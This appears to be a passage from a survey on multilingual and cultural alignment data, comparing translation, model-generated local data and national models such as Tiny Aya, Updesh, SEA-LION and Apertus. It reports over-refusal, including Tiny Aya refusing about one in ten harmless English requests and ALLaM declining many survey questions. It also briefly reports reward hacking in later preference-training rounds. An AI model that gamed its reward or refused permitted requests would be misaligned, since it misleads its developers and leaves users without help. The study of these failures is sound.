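The simplest method is a fixed rule that sends all Ukrainian prompts to one teacher and all Turkish prompts to another. It works only if the developer already knows which teacher is better in each language.

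A second way is to generate an answer with every teacher and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model is trained to predict how much people would like an answer. Odumakinde and colleagues had nine teachers, so they generated nine answers for each prompt and kept one.

The third way replaces most of that work with a router, a small model that predicts from the prompt alone which teacher would do best. Suppose three teachers answer a Turkish prompt and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0. To turn these scores into shares, training raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 2.7, 7.4 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, 11.1, to get shares of 24, 67 and 9 percent. The router learns to predict these shares. After training, it sends each new prompt to the teacher with the highest predicted share, so only one teacher has to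 write an answer.

To test the methods, Odumakinde and colleagues trained the same small model on the 70,000 answers each method selected, then had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' replies. Compared with picking a teacher at random, asking every teacher improved the win rate by 119.5 percent, the fixed rule by 76.8 percent and the router by 40.6 percent. The advantage of asking every teacher over relying on the best single teacher is less clear, since the abstract reports an improvement of up to 56.5 percent and the introduction 28.1 percent.

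Of the seven languages tested, those with the fewest resources gained the most, but none of the seven came from Joshi's classes 0 to 2. If every teacher model writes poor Wolof, the best answer will still be in poor Wolof, and the reward model may not be able to identify it.

Cohere used the ask-every-teacher method for the two models in *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which cover 23 fairly well-resourced languages instead of 101. The same scored answers can also serve as preference pairs for DPO, with the highest-scoring answer to a prompt as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Dang and colleagues then ran three more rounds in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the result. Further rounds added little and sometimes led to reward hacking, where a model learns tricks that raise its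 score without improving its answers.

They measured the effect of each step on the smaller model by comparing the model's answers with those of Google's Gemma 2 on difficult prompts in 23 languages. Cohere's previous model won 39.1 percent of these comparisons. Training on the selected answers raised this to 48.2 percent, averaging the parameters of several models trained on different language families raised it to 53.3 percent, and preference training raised it to 60.4 percent.

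These figures come from a model judge. Dang and colleagues chose it over a smaller, more lenient version, which gave their model a win rate 9.3 points higher. The test prompts were translated from English into the other 22 languages with Google Translate, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model answers questions that speakers would ask on their own.

On a test of general knowledge in the same languages, the smaller Aya Expanse scored 53.7 percent, well below Gemma 2's 62.6 percent. Its better answers to open questions did not come with better general knowledge, most of which a model acquires in pretraining. No step in the recipe involved new writing by speakers.

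### How Tiny Aya combines the methods

Tiny Aya, released in early 2026, returned to wider coverage, with 70 languages. It has 3.35 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. Salamanca and colleagues started with data translated from English, then tried to fix the problems that translation had introduced.

For some of the conversational data, the team had a model rewrite the translated prompts in three ways. The first removes unnatural wording. The second adapts the content to the culture, so that a request for a Thanksgiving menu might become one for a local festival menu. The third makes the task harder and more specific. An earlier Cohere experiment had tested this kind of rewriting. For each language, the team picked the rewriting model that translated best into it, assuming that a good translator also writes fluently.

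The three teachers that wrote answers were Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek's V3 and Cohere's own Command A, which also combined the answers. Aya Expanse had instead kept one teacher's entire answer. Combining answers helps if, for example, one teacher writes fluent Khmer but gets a date wrong and another gets the date right in clumsy Khmer.

The method gives Command A strong influence. It was one of the teachers, and it wrote the final answers under instructions to produce only safe and helpful ones. What it treats as safe in English tends to become the standard in Swahili and Lao as well. Command A officially supports only 23 languages, and most of the languages it worked in for Tiny Aya are not among them.

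The team also trained three regional models: one for the languages of Africa, West Asia and Europe, one for those of the Asia-Pacific region, West Asia and Europe, and one for South Asian languages. It trained a global model on all regions together. English was still the largest single language in every training mixture because some datasets existed only in English.

Regional training made the models better at their own languages, but it could also make them less safe and less consistent at following instructions. Salamanca and colleagues therefore merged each regional model with the global one. Two models with the same design have matching parameters, which can be averaged one by one. If a parameter is 0.2 in the global model and 0.6 in the regional one, an equal merge sets it to 0.4, and giving the regional model a quarter of the weight sets it to 0.3. The team tried several formulas and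 weightings, then chose the version that did best across the region's languages without losing safety.

Merging made all three regional models safer, though not as safe as the global one. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, the global model answered safely at least 87.0 percent of the time in every language, while each merged regional model's lowest rate was between 77.5 and 82.9 percent. But the regional models translated better from English than the global model did, with the largest gain in South Asian languages and the smallest in African ones.

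### How well Tiny Aya works

The table compares the global version of Tiny Aya with two models of similar size, Google's Gemma3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. The spread is the standard deviation across languages, so a low number means the model performs about equally well in all of them.

| Test | Tiny Aya | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers, 66 languages (0–100) | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
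| Spread of those scores across languages | 6.2 | 24.9 | 18.3 |
| General knowledge, 42 languages (%) | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| School maths, 35 languages (%) | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| School maths, African languages only (%) | 39.2 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| Safe answers to harmful prompts, average of 10 languages (%) | 91.1 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Safe answers in the worst of those languages (%) | 87.0 | 79.9 | 53.7 |
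| Harmless English prompts refused (%) | 10.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Unsafe English prompts answered (%) | 15.5 | 44.0 | 35.5 |

Tiny Aya's main advantage is that it performs evenly across languages. Gemma's average of 77.6 with a spread of 24.9 probably means that it does well in most languages and very badly in a few that it doesn't really cover. Tiny Aya is much better for speakers of those few languages, but Qwen3.5-4B is likely to be more useful to a speaker of German or Japanese who wants facts or mathematics.

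Tiny Aya's open-ended scores may be somewhat inflated. The two translation systems that produced its training data also translated the test prompts, so it had already been trained on text in their style. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the alignment data, because the three models differ in their pretraining too.

A similar caution applies to safety, since Command A shaped the training answers and also judged whether the MultiJail responses were safe. If its standard of safety is wrong in some respect, Tiny Aya would have learned the same error and the judge would not have caught it. But in some languages the gap between models is too large for this to explain it fully. In Swahili, Tiny Aya answered safely 94 percent of the time, while a small model from Mistral gave unsafe answers to 37 percent of the prompts and invalid ones to another 44 percent. Salamanca and colleagues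 found that their models were safest in languages for which the SFT data included examples.

Tiny Aya's caution led it to refuse about one in ten harmless requests in English, roughly three times as many as Gemma, but it also answered far fewer unsafe ones.

Results on local knowledge were weaker. In one test, models judge whether behaviour in everyday social situations is acceptable in each of 75 countries. With the questions in the local language, the best result came from a Tiny Aya model in 39 countries and from Gemma in the rest. That is not much of a lead, since the comparison included four Tiny Aya models and only one Gemma model. On a second test, of ordinary facts such as what school cafeterias serve in Algeria, the Tiny Aya models were ahead in 8 of 16 countries and regions.

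On both tests, the Tiny Aya models generally did better when the questions were in English. On the test of everyday facts, the gap was widest for Africa and South Asia, so people there would on average get better answers about their own food and customs by asking in English than in the local language.

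## The case for generating data from local knowledge

Translated examples start from English prompts, and Aya's volunteers could write or edit only about 3,000 examples per language on average. Supporters of generated data point out that strong models can now write in many languages. If a developer gives such a model local material, such as an encyclopedia article about a Tamil harvest festival, the topics and assumptions in the data come from Tamil Nadu rather than an American prompt.

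A model that generates data without local material draws on its pretraining, which leans heavily toward English. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *C-Mining* that its output slides back toward the dominant culture, so the quality of the data depends largely on the quality of the starting material, known as seeds. Researchers have grounded generated data in survey answers, social media posts, dialogues between invented people, and documents.

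### Survey answers

The World Values Survey puts the same questions about family, religion and politics to people in many countries. *CultureLLM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned 50 of the survey's questions into training data for nine cultures. One question asks whether men make better political leaders than women. The training answer is "Disagree" for English-speaking culture, represented by the United States, and "Strongly agree" for Arabic culture, represented by Jordan and Iraq.

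Fifty examples are too few to train on, so GPT-4 reworded each question in five ways, and a program then made two versions of each by swapping in synonyms. That added 500 examples. The answers stayed the same, so the model learned the respondents' opinions rather than GPT-4's. The program kept a new version only if its meaning, as measured by a language model, was close enough to the original's. This filter still let through a version in which the goal of making one's parents proud became bringing "vanity" to them.

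Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on these data cost about $6 per culture and raised its scores by 8.1 percent on average. Most of the tests measured how well the model spotted hate speech, spam or abuse in the culture's main language, so they are weak evidence of how well it answers users' questions. Scores were lower with 1,000 generated examples than with 500.

A survey average can also misrepresent the people surveyed. If half of them strongly agree with a statement and half disagree, the average on a four-point scale is "Agree", which nobody chose. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on the World Values Survey alone can make a model's versions of different cultures more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia articles and short scenarios about social norms made those versions more distinct, and the scenarios helped most.

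### Social media posts

Surveys cover values but not habits such as tipping or what children eat on Saturdays. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, looked for these in 720,000 English comments on TikTok videos with the hashtags "cultural difference" and "culture shock". They processed the comments in five steps:

1. A small classifier picked out about 400,000 comments that dealt with culture.
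2. A language model extracted the group, the setting and the behaviour from each comment, and noted whether the commenter agreed that people behave this way.
3. A program grouped similar descriptions and dropped any group with fewer than five.
4. Another model summarized each group in one entry, and the program calculated the share of commenters who agreed.
5. Filters and human checks removed offensive content and personal details.

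The result was about 12,000 entries. One is that Norwegian families eat sweets only on Saturdays, with an agreement of 0.8. Another is that customers in Australia rarely tip, with an agreement of 0.5. The agreement share preserves some of the disagreement that a survey average hides.

The gains from training were small. On a 100-point measure of whether an answer contained the relevant cultural knowledge, the open model Mixtral rose from 66.9 to 67.5 with SFT and to 68.7 with DPO. Two human judges compared 50 of the DPO model's answers with the original model's and found them better in 36 percent of cases, equal in 49 percent and worse in the remaining 15 percent. The judges often found it hard to decide, partly because they were not from the cultures in question.

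The comments are also biased. People tend to post when something surprises them, so ordinary habits are underrepresented. The person describing a country may also be a tourist. One entry about Alabamians, with an agreement of 1.0, mentions them liking "In and Out", apparently the Californian burger chain. Shi and colleagues used only English comments because the open models they relied on handled other languages poorly.

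### Dialogues between invented people

A survey answer gives an opinion without a reason. *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024), whose team overlaps with CultureLLM's, tried to supply the reasons by having GPT-3.5 play two characters in conversation. Lily, who represents English-speaking culture, talks to characters from other cultures, such as Abdul, who is Arab. She might ask him what he thinks of making one's parents proud as a main goal in life. The prompt includes the answer that survey respondents from Abdul's culture gave and tells the model to keep to it. Without this instruction, Abdul expressed opinions that contradicted those of Arab respondents.

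The team used 4,100 survey questions and answers to generate 41,000 dialogues. GPT-4 then extracted opinions from the dialogues, for example that Arabs see their parents' happiness as their own success. The team discarded opinions that were off topic, contradicted the survey or nearly duplicated others. Models trained on the remaining opinions beat GPT-4 on 26 content-moderation tasks in five cultures and came close on the others. The survey respondents supplied only the opinions, while the reasons came from GPT-3.5, whose pretraining was mostly in English.

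CulturePark also has only a few characters per culture. Census-based persona sets, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, deal with this by creating large numbers of imagined people whose ages, jobs and home regions match official statistics. If a third of the adults in a district are farmers, so are about a third of that district's personas. A developer can then ask a model to write a question each persona might ask. The mix of people is more realistic, but a census doesn't record a farmer's sense of humour or her views on marriage. The model has to invent those, and the result can be a caricature.

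### From a Wikipedia page to a finished example

CultureLLM, CultureBank and CulturePark all produced their training data in English. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) generated data in the target languages. Its dataset, Updesh, has 9.5 million examples in English and 13 Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Urdu and Assamese.

The team chose the method by the type of task. They argue that reasoning depends little on language or culture, so they used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to translate mathematics problems, puzzles, reading comprehension questions and similar tasks from English collections. This produced about 6.8 million examples, and they kept the roughly 500,000 originals for the English part. Open-ended writing needs local facts and natural wording, so they used Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to write 2.15 million examples based on Wikipedia pages. Although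 the dataset is the best-developed case for generation, about 70 percent of it is translated.

Suppose the pipeline picks the Malayalam Wikipedia page about Onam, the harvest festival of Kerala:

1. Qwen3 receives the page and an instruction to write a question that requires facts from different parts of the text. One paragraph explains that families lay out flower carpets to welcome the legendary king Mahabali. Another gives the day on which, by tradition, he returns.
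2. The model writes a question in Malayalam, such as "Whom do the flower carpets welcome, and on which day do people expect him?"
3. In a second pass, the model answers from the page: "They welcome King Mahabali, whom people expect on Thiruvonam, the main day of the festival."
4. A program checks that the text is in Malayalam and does not repeat itself too much, then adds the pair to the dataset.

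The question was never in English, and the model could take the facts from the page instead of from memory. The model can also use the same page to write a summary, an explanation of causes and effects, or a conversation between two personas. For creative writing, it first turns the facts into a story, then writes a prompt that could have led to it.

Chitale and colleagues also collected 26,800 articles about festivals, food, crafts, architecture and religious practices by following Wikipedia's categories for Indian culture two or three levels down. They generated 374,000 questions and answers from these articles, about 4 percent of Updesh. That is roughly 26,800 per language, which suggests they used the same articles for all 14 languages. If so, Updesh has questions in Punjabi about the Kerala festival Onam, and this material is local to India more than to the speakers of each language.

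Native speakers of five of the languages rated 2,000 of the generated examples from 0 to 2 on several criteria. Only 27 of about 10,000 ratings were zeros.

### Whether generation beats translation

To compare the two methods, Chitale and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, on each part of Updesh separately and on all of it together. In the table, the understanding score is the average on multiple-choice tests. The writing score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely translations and summaries match human ones. The last two columns come from a separate ranking of only Phi-4 models on Indian users' questions.

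| Training data | Llama: understanding | Llama: writing | Phi-4: understanding | Phi-4: writing | Phi-4: contests won | Phi-4: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56.2 | 28.6 | – | – |
| Translated reasoning only | 41.5 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 1.8 | 46.4% | 1537 |
| Generated only | 48.5 | 19.7 | 59.2 | 32.0 | 52.1% | 1483 |
| Both | 44.0 | 32.3 | 59.2 | 32.7 | 61.8% | 1607 |

Chitale and colleagues conclude that their generation method is superior to "naive translation". The experiment can't establish this, because the two parts of Updesh differ in their tasks as well as in how the team made them. Four of the five writing tests are translation tests. The generated part includes about 418,000 translation exercises, while the translated part consists of puzzles, mathematics and similar tasks. Phi-4's writing score fell from 28.6 to 1.8 after training on the translated part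 alone. Stilted wording in the training data is unlikely to have caused so large a drop. More likely, the model was trained so heavily on solving problems that it no longer followed simple requests to translate.

Phi-4 did almost as well with the generated data alone as with the full dataset, even though the generated data had less than a quarter of the examples. Llama got its best understanding score with the generated data alone, but its writing score was 39 percent lower without the translated data. This suggests that the two parts complement each other.

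The team also compared Updesh with three older collections. Phi-4's average writing score was 34.2 without any of this training. It rose to 36.6 with Updesh, but fell to 24.5 with Bactrian-X and to about 14 with either a sample of the Aya Collection or IndicAlign, a mixed collection for Indian languages. Of the four collections, Updesh also gave Phi-4 the highest understanding score, but Llama scored higher on understanding with Bactrian-X (45.4) than with Updesh (42.9).

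The ranking is closer to ordinary use. The team worked with a non-profit to gather 4,399 questions from local people in 11 Indian languages about health, education, money and law. One Punjabi speaker asked how to check whether a man who demands your documents is really a government official. A Malayalam speaker asked whether building muscle requires protein powder. GPT-4o compared the models' answers in pairs, about 92,000 times.

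The rating is an Elo score, as used in chess. Beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one, and the score changes after every contest, so it depends partly on their order. This may be why the translated-only model has a higher rating than the generated-only model, 1537 against 1483, although it won fewer contests. The gap is modest on both measures.

The IndicAlign model was rated 1659, above the standard Updesh model at 1607. IndicAlign combines existing datasets, translations, conversations generated from Wikipedia pages about India, and examples written by people. Bactrian-X scored 1311, and the Aya sample came last with 1208. The highest-rated model, at 1696, was a second Updesh model trained with half the maximum sequence length. Halving the maximum length raised the rating by 89 points, more than the 54-point gap between the generated-only and translated-only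 models.

A fairer test would use the same task for both methods. For example, a team could train one model on English creative-writing prompts and stories translated into Odia, and another on the same number of prompts and stories generated from Odia pages. Odia speakers could then compare the two models' outputs.

### Choosing topics that belong to one culture

Most Wikipedia pages are about subjects that every culture shares, such as chemistry or football results. Zeng and colleagues, at the Chinese company Huawei, developed a way to find the culture-specific pages without asking people or a language model to judge them.

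The C-Mining method uses a multilingual model that converts text into embeddings, lists of numbers that work like coordinates. Texts with similar meanings get nearby coordinates, even in different languages, so the English, Japanese and German articles on mathematics end up close together. The Chinese term *jianghu*, which refers to a world of wandering fighters and outlaws with its own moral code, has no real equivalent elsewhere, so its neighbours are mostly other Chinese articles.

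C-Mining first cleans each language's Wikipedia by removing entries such as dates and measurements, then keeps articles that are typical of their topic and whose paragraphs fit together. It then pools the articles from all languages and groups them by their coordinates. A group counts as culture-specific if it has at least five articles and more than 80 percent of them are in one language. For example, a group of 50 articles with 45 in Japanese passes, at 90 percent, but one with 20 in Japanese, 15 in German and 15 in French fails, because its largest share is 40 percent.

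Qwen3-235B then wrote training examples from the central articles of each selected group. The examples included multiple-choice questions, judgements about what is acceptable in a given situation, and open questions. Zeng and colleagues produced 50,000 examples and used them to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They compared the result, on four tests of cultural knowledge and norms, with the same model fine-tuned using earlier methods.

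| Test of Qwen2.5-7B | No added data | CultureLLM data | CultureBank data | C-Mining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench-Hard (%) | 34.75 | 38.99 | 40.13 | 40.78 |
| CultureScope | 80.64 | 77.75 | 82.56 | 82.65 |
| SAGE | 93.19 | 90.02 | 96.23 | 96.59 |
| BLEnD | 77.12 | 74.75 | 77.75 | 80.94 |

CulturalBench-Hard consists of true-or-false judgements about customs in 45 regions. A model has to judge several proposed answers to each question, so a score below 50 percent isn't necessarily worse than guessing. C-Mining raised the score from 34.75 to 40.78 percent, but CultureBank's English TikTok comments raised it almost as much, a difference of about 8 of the test's 1,228 questions. C-Mining's clearest lead is on BLEnD, which tests everyday knowledge. CultureLLM's survey data lowered three of the four scores, which fits the warning in *From Surveys to Narratives* that survey data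 can interfere with factual knowledge.

A test with randomly chosen Wikipedia seeds gives better evidence for the method. These seeds lowered the CulturalBench-Hard score of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, from 44.62 to 43.31 percent, while C-Mining's seeds raised it to 46.98. Grounding in documents is therefore not enough if the documents have nothing to do with culture. Zeng and colleagues also estimate that finding seeds among a million entries costs about $11 with C-Mining, compared with $1,750 with a commercial language model and more than $50,000 with human workers. These figures exclude the cost of writing the examples.

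Language experts rated C-Mining's seeds as more culturally specific than those of an earlier method, but only in English, German, Japanese, Chinese, French and Spanish. The method may work less well in smaller languages. If the embedding model represents a language poorly, even that language's article on mathematics may have an embedding far from those of the same article in other languages, and C-Mining would wrongly treat it as culturally specific.

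Another option is to start with a list of topics and look for pages that match. *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined five library classification systems, including the Chinese and Japanese ones, into 12 broad subjects and 130 narrower ones. GPT-4, instructed to answer as a local would, then proposed more than 1,000 keywords per language. For each keyword, the system retrieved Wikipedia pages in English and the target language, extracted facts, and wrote a question and an answer. This produced 19,360 question-answer pairs in seven languages.

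Native speakers checked 120 question-answer pairs per language and approved nearly 99 percent of the answers. They found 95 percent of the Spanish questions culturally relevant, but only 71 percent of the Arabic and 67 percent of the Korean ones. A correct answer in good Korean may therefore have little relevance to Korean culture. The team built CultureSynth to test models and did not train a model on it, so its value as alignment data is unknown.

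### One adapter per culture or one shared model

Data from several cultures may contain conflicting answers. The CultureLLM data, for example, contain opposite answers to the question about male political leaders. A single model has to learn both answers and tell from the prompt which one applies. A developer can instead train a separate model for each culture. CultureLLM tested both approaches and found that the separate models improved on GPT-3.5 by 8.1 percent and the shared model by just over 4 percent.

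A separate full-size model for each culture would be expensive to store and run, so developers can instead use adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves while its own parameters stay fixed. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter per culture for Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish tasks, and did the same for questions about China, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Turkey. A router prompt has the main model name the culture most relevant to each input, and the system switches on that culture's adapter. If no culture fits, the main model answers alone.

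The team's system, CultureManager, also generates its own training data. GPT-4o writes search queries, a program retrieves web pages, and GPT-4o turns them into about 1,000 examples per culture in the format of the target task. If the task is to detect gender bias in Chinese text, the examples are labelled sentences about, say, village families who put their sons' education first.

CultureManager had the best average in eight of the ten comparisons. This result is better evidence for the system as a whole than for its adapters, because most of the rival methods used survey data that did not match the tasks. The team also trained both shared and separate models on CultureLLM's data, which gives a cleaner test of separation. The shared model did better in six of the ten comparisons, including Arabic tasks, where it scored 56.6 against 49.7. When the team used the plain survey questions without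 the reworded ones, separate training did better in seven of ten. For CultureManager's own data, the team reports that pooling the cultures hurt performance noticeably, and suggests that mixing several task formats made the interference worse.

The evidence that cultures interfere with one another in a shared model is mixed, and some scores varied by more than 10 points between repeated runs. Adapters are a reasonable choice when the data contain opposite answers to the same question, but a shared model can do better when cultures have information in common.

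Adapters also depend on the router. It chose correctly more than 95 percent of the time on most tasks, though less often on spam, which has little to do with culture. In these tests, the language of a text or a country named in it probably often showed which adapter to use. But a question in Spanish about wedding gifts could come from Madrid or Bogotá, and the router can't pick the right adapter without more information.

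### What the sources leave out

Generated data can only be as local as their source material. Updesh, C-Mining and CultureSynth all rely on Wikipedia, which Chitale and colleagues acknowledge poorly documents many customs of India's underrepresented communities. They expect their data to favour well-documented urban practices over rural and minority ones. A model can write fluent Tamil questions about a famous temple festival, but not about a village ritual that nobody has described online. CultureManager's web searches cover more than Wikipedia does but are still limited to what people have published.

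The method also needs a model that can already write the language. Qwen3 often produced Bengali when the team asked for Assamese, which has about 15 million speakers and a script closely related to Bengali's. The Updesh team also tested its Llama model on 16 languages of the region that were missing from the training data. The model's translation score for Bhojpuri, a close relative of Hindi, rose from 14.8 to 32.3. Its scores stayed below 7 for Bodo, Manipuri and Santali, which belong to other language families.

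## The case for regional and national models

Whoever builds a model decides which languages get data, who writes and rates the examples, what the model should refuse, and which country's copyright and privacy rules apply. Supporters of regional and national models want a public body close to the users to make these decisions. In *Apertus 1.5*, the report on a Swiss public model, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compare language models to infrastructure and present open models from public institutions as "the alternative to dependence on a few providers".

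Supporters of regional and national models also give practical reasons for building them. An organization that runs a model on its own machines keeps control of its data, and people who have built a model can train the next generation of engineers. Most models that companies call open are released without the data and recipes used to make them, so outsiders can't see how the developers arrived at the model's values.

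A country can train its own model from scratch or adapt a foreign one. Adapting is far cheaper, but it gives the country less control.

### Southeast Asia: SEA-LION

SEA-LION is a family of models from AI Singapore, with funding from Singapore's National Research Foundation. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the latest version, which comes in two sizes, with 30 and 120 billion parameters. The team started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models and continued their pretraining on a mixture of data that favoured Southeast Asian languages. They trained the larger model on 33.5 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words).

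For alignment, the team took prompts from its own collection, SEA-Instruct, with equal shares for English and the region's main languages, including Thai, Malay, Tamil and Burmese. Some of the training was ordinary SFT on the collection's answers. The main method was on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from a teacher's reaction to its own answers:

1. The model in training answers a prompt.
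2. The teacher, NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, reads the answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Training reduces the gap between the model and the teacher, which is the sum of p × ln(p / q) over the possible tokens, where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. If the model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the gap is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(1/3), or about 0.33. The gap is zero when the model and the teacher give the same probabilities.

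Because the teacher influences every word, the Singaporean model can pick up NVIDIA's decisions about what to refuse or how to discuss religion along with the teacher's reasoning skills. The team then merged the result with NVIDIA's aligned models, which brought in more of NVIDIA's choices. Although the Singaporean team picked the languages and prompts, much of the model's behaviour probably still comes from NVIDIA.

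In return, the adaptation was cheap. Based on the hardware the team lists, the larger model took roughly 8,700 chip-hours, which would cost about $26,000 at $3 per chip-hour, excluding salaries and data.

The SEA-LION team recorded local norms mainly as tests. Native speakers helped plan and build its test suite, SEA-HELM. In one part, for Filipino, the model has to respond suitably to situations that people in the Philippines might face. Another test, SEA-SafeguardBench, which several SEA-LION developers also worked on, checks whether a model can recognize prompts and replies that are unsafe or inappropriate in the region.

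The larger model's overall SEA-HELM score rose from 49.3 to 63.4. The table gives its culture and safety scores, corrected for guessing.

| Language | Culture: NVIDIA's model | Culture: SEA-LION | Safety: NVIDIA's model | Safety: SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 53.1 | 71.7 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 48.8 | 67.9 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 41.5 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
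| Tamil | 18.8 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 50.2 | 62.0 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 35.5 | 50.8 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

The larger model's cultural scores rose in all seven languages, which is good evidence that regional training can add local knowledge. But its safety scores fell in Indonesian and Filipino and barely changed in Thai and Vietnamese. The smaller model's safety score also fell in Indonesian, and stayed at zero in Burmese and Tamil. Its cultural scores were mixed, so the cultural gains may depend on model size.

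Adapting a foreign model also meant keeping its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. NVIDIA's tokenizer uses about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer, which makes those languages harder for a model to learn and more expensive to use.

A separate safety filter can also apply regional rules, since it can check any model's replies. *SEA-Guard* (2026) compares filters made for Southeast Asia with Google's Model Armor on SEA-SafeguardBench. It uses F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a filter catches more unsafe replies and raises fewer false alarms. The largest SEA-Guard filter averaged 79.8 across eight languages, against 41.9 for Model Armor. But it also flagged 26.5 percent of the harmless replies, compared with 9.7 percent for Model Armor.

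### The Arab world: ALLaM, Fanar and Jais 2

Three Gulf states support separate Arabic models. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body, developed ALLaM. The Qatar Computing Research Institute built Fanar with support from Qatar's communications ministry. In Abu Dhabi, the state-backed technology group G42 and a public university, MBZUAI, developed Jais 2 with the American chip company Cerebras.

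These projects also rely partly on foreign models and English text. ALLaM's developers extended an English model with new vocabulary and Arabic text, some of it translated from English. One version of Fanar started from Google's Gemma.

Fanar applies local norms in an unusual way. It sends questions about Islam to a separate system that looks up passages in a chosen set of religious sources and bases its answer on them. This makes it easier for a scholar to check where an answer came from. It also gives considerable power to whoever chooses the sources, since schools of Islamic law disagree.

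Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries, most of them much poorer than the Gulf states. People in Morocco or Sudan who want a model built for Arabic may end up with one that reflects the norms of Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the UAE. The case for local control is weaker for them, although a Gulf model may still suit them better than an American one.

General tests give little evidence of how well these models fit Arab users. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, the report on Switzerland's first model, tested the small version of ALLaM on everyday cultural knowledge from many countries. It scored 66.4 percent, slightly below the 67.3 percent of Meta's Llama model of similar size. The questions are in English and mostly about countries outside the Arab world. Opinion surveys are also hard to use, because ALLaM refuses many of the sensitive questions.

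### Switzerland: Apertus and its charter

Switzerland trained its model from scratch. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Their strategic partner is Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecoms company, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website. Hernández-Cano and colleagues pretrained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the data not in English. This was about 450 times as much text as the SEA-LION team used to adapt its larger model.

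Building from scratch let the Swiss team apply its own legal standard. The team left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when older archives still held copies, and dropped alignment data with restrictive licences. But in a trial with a popular instruction collection, filtering by licence lowered the average score on multilingual tests by 4.3 percent.

The 4.2 million examples for SFT came mostly from existing open collections, many of them written by models. The specifically Swiss part is small, with about 46,000 examples in Romansh (a national language with some 60,000 speakers), about 6,000 in Swiss German dialects, and 226 questions and answers based on the Swiss AI Charter.

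The team wrote the charter to say how the model should behave. Its 11 articles draw on values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. One article tells the model to support fair group decisions, and another tells it to keep humans in control. The charter mattered most in the training on controversial questions, which had four steps:

1. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B went through an existing collection of prompts and marked the controversial ones, meaning those whose answer depends on a person's values. Its labels were 73 percent accurate on a sample that people had also labelled. The people all agreed on only 52 percent of that sample. The team then added prompts from PRISM and from a set for testing toxic replies, which brought the controversial group to about 73,000.
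2. Five Llama and Qwen models answered the controversial prompts, sometimes in the role of a persona based on the charter. Apertus wrote ten answers of its own to each prompt.
3. Qwen3-32B read the whole charter and scored every answer from 1 to 9 for how well it complied, then compared the best five directly.
4. Training made answers more or less likely according to their rank. An answer that scored at least as high as eight of Apertus's own ten got a reward of 0.8.

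Swiss researchers wrote the principles, but American and Chinese models wrote most of the outside answers, and Qwen, a Chinese model, judged which answers followed the principles. A charter limits the influence of foreign models but doesn't remove it. For example, neutrality could mean refusing to take a side on Taiwan or describing each side's view, and Qwen's interpretation would affect which answer Apertus was trained to prefer.

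To check the charter, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Excluding unsure answers, 97.3 percent agreed with the principles. This is weak evidence that the charter is distinctively Swiss, because few people anywhere would object to clear answers or to preventing harm, and the team didn't survey anyone outside Switzerland. Respondents ranked knowledge and sound reasoning first, and collective decision-making, perhaps the most Swiss of the principles, among the least important.

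Local knowledge was also a weak point. On the team's own test of facts about Switzerland, the larger Apertus scored 67.2 percent, while Llama 3.3, an American model of the same size, scored 74.3. The smaller Apertus beat the smaller Llama, 63.1 to 60.0. Apertus was clearly better at Romansh. The larger model scored 37.3 out of 100 for overlap with a human translation when translating into German from Sursilvan, a written variety of Romansh, and Llama scored 28.0.

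Xu and colleagues released Apertus 1.5 in October 2026, along with the scored answers and the preference pairs they built from them. They added a new final stage of charter training to the 8-billion-parameter model but not to the 70-billion one. The team may soon have feedback from real users too, since Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, will share what users of its AI assistant volunteer, as Netzwoche reported in *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

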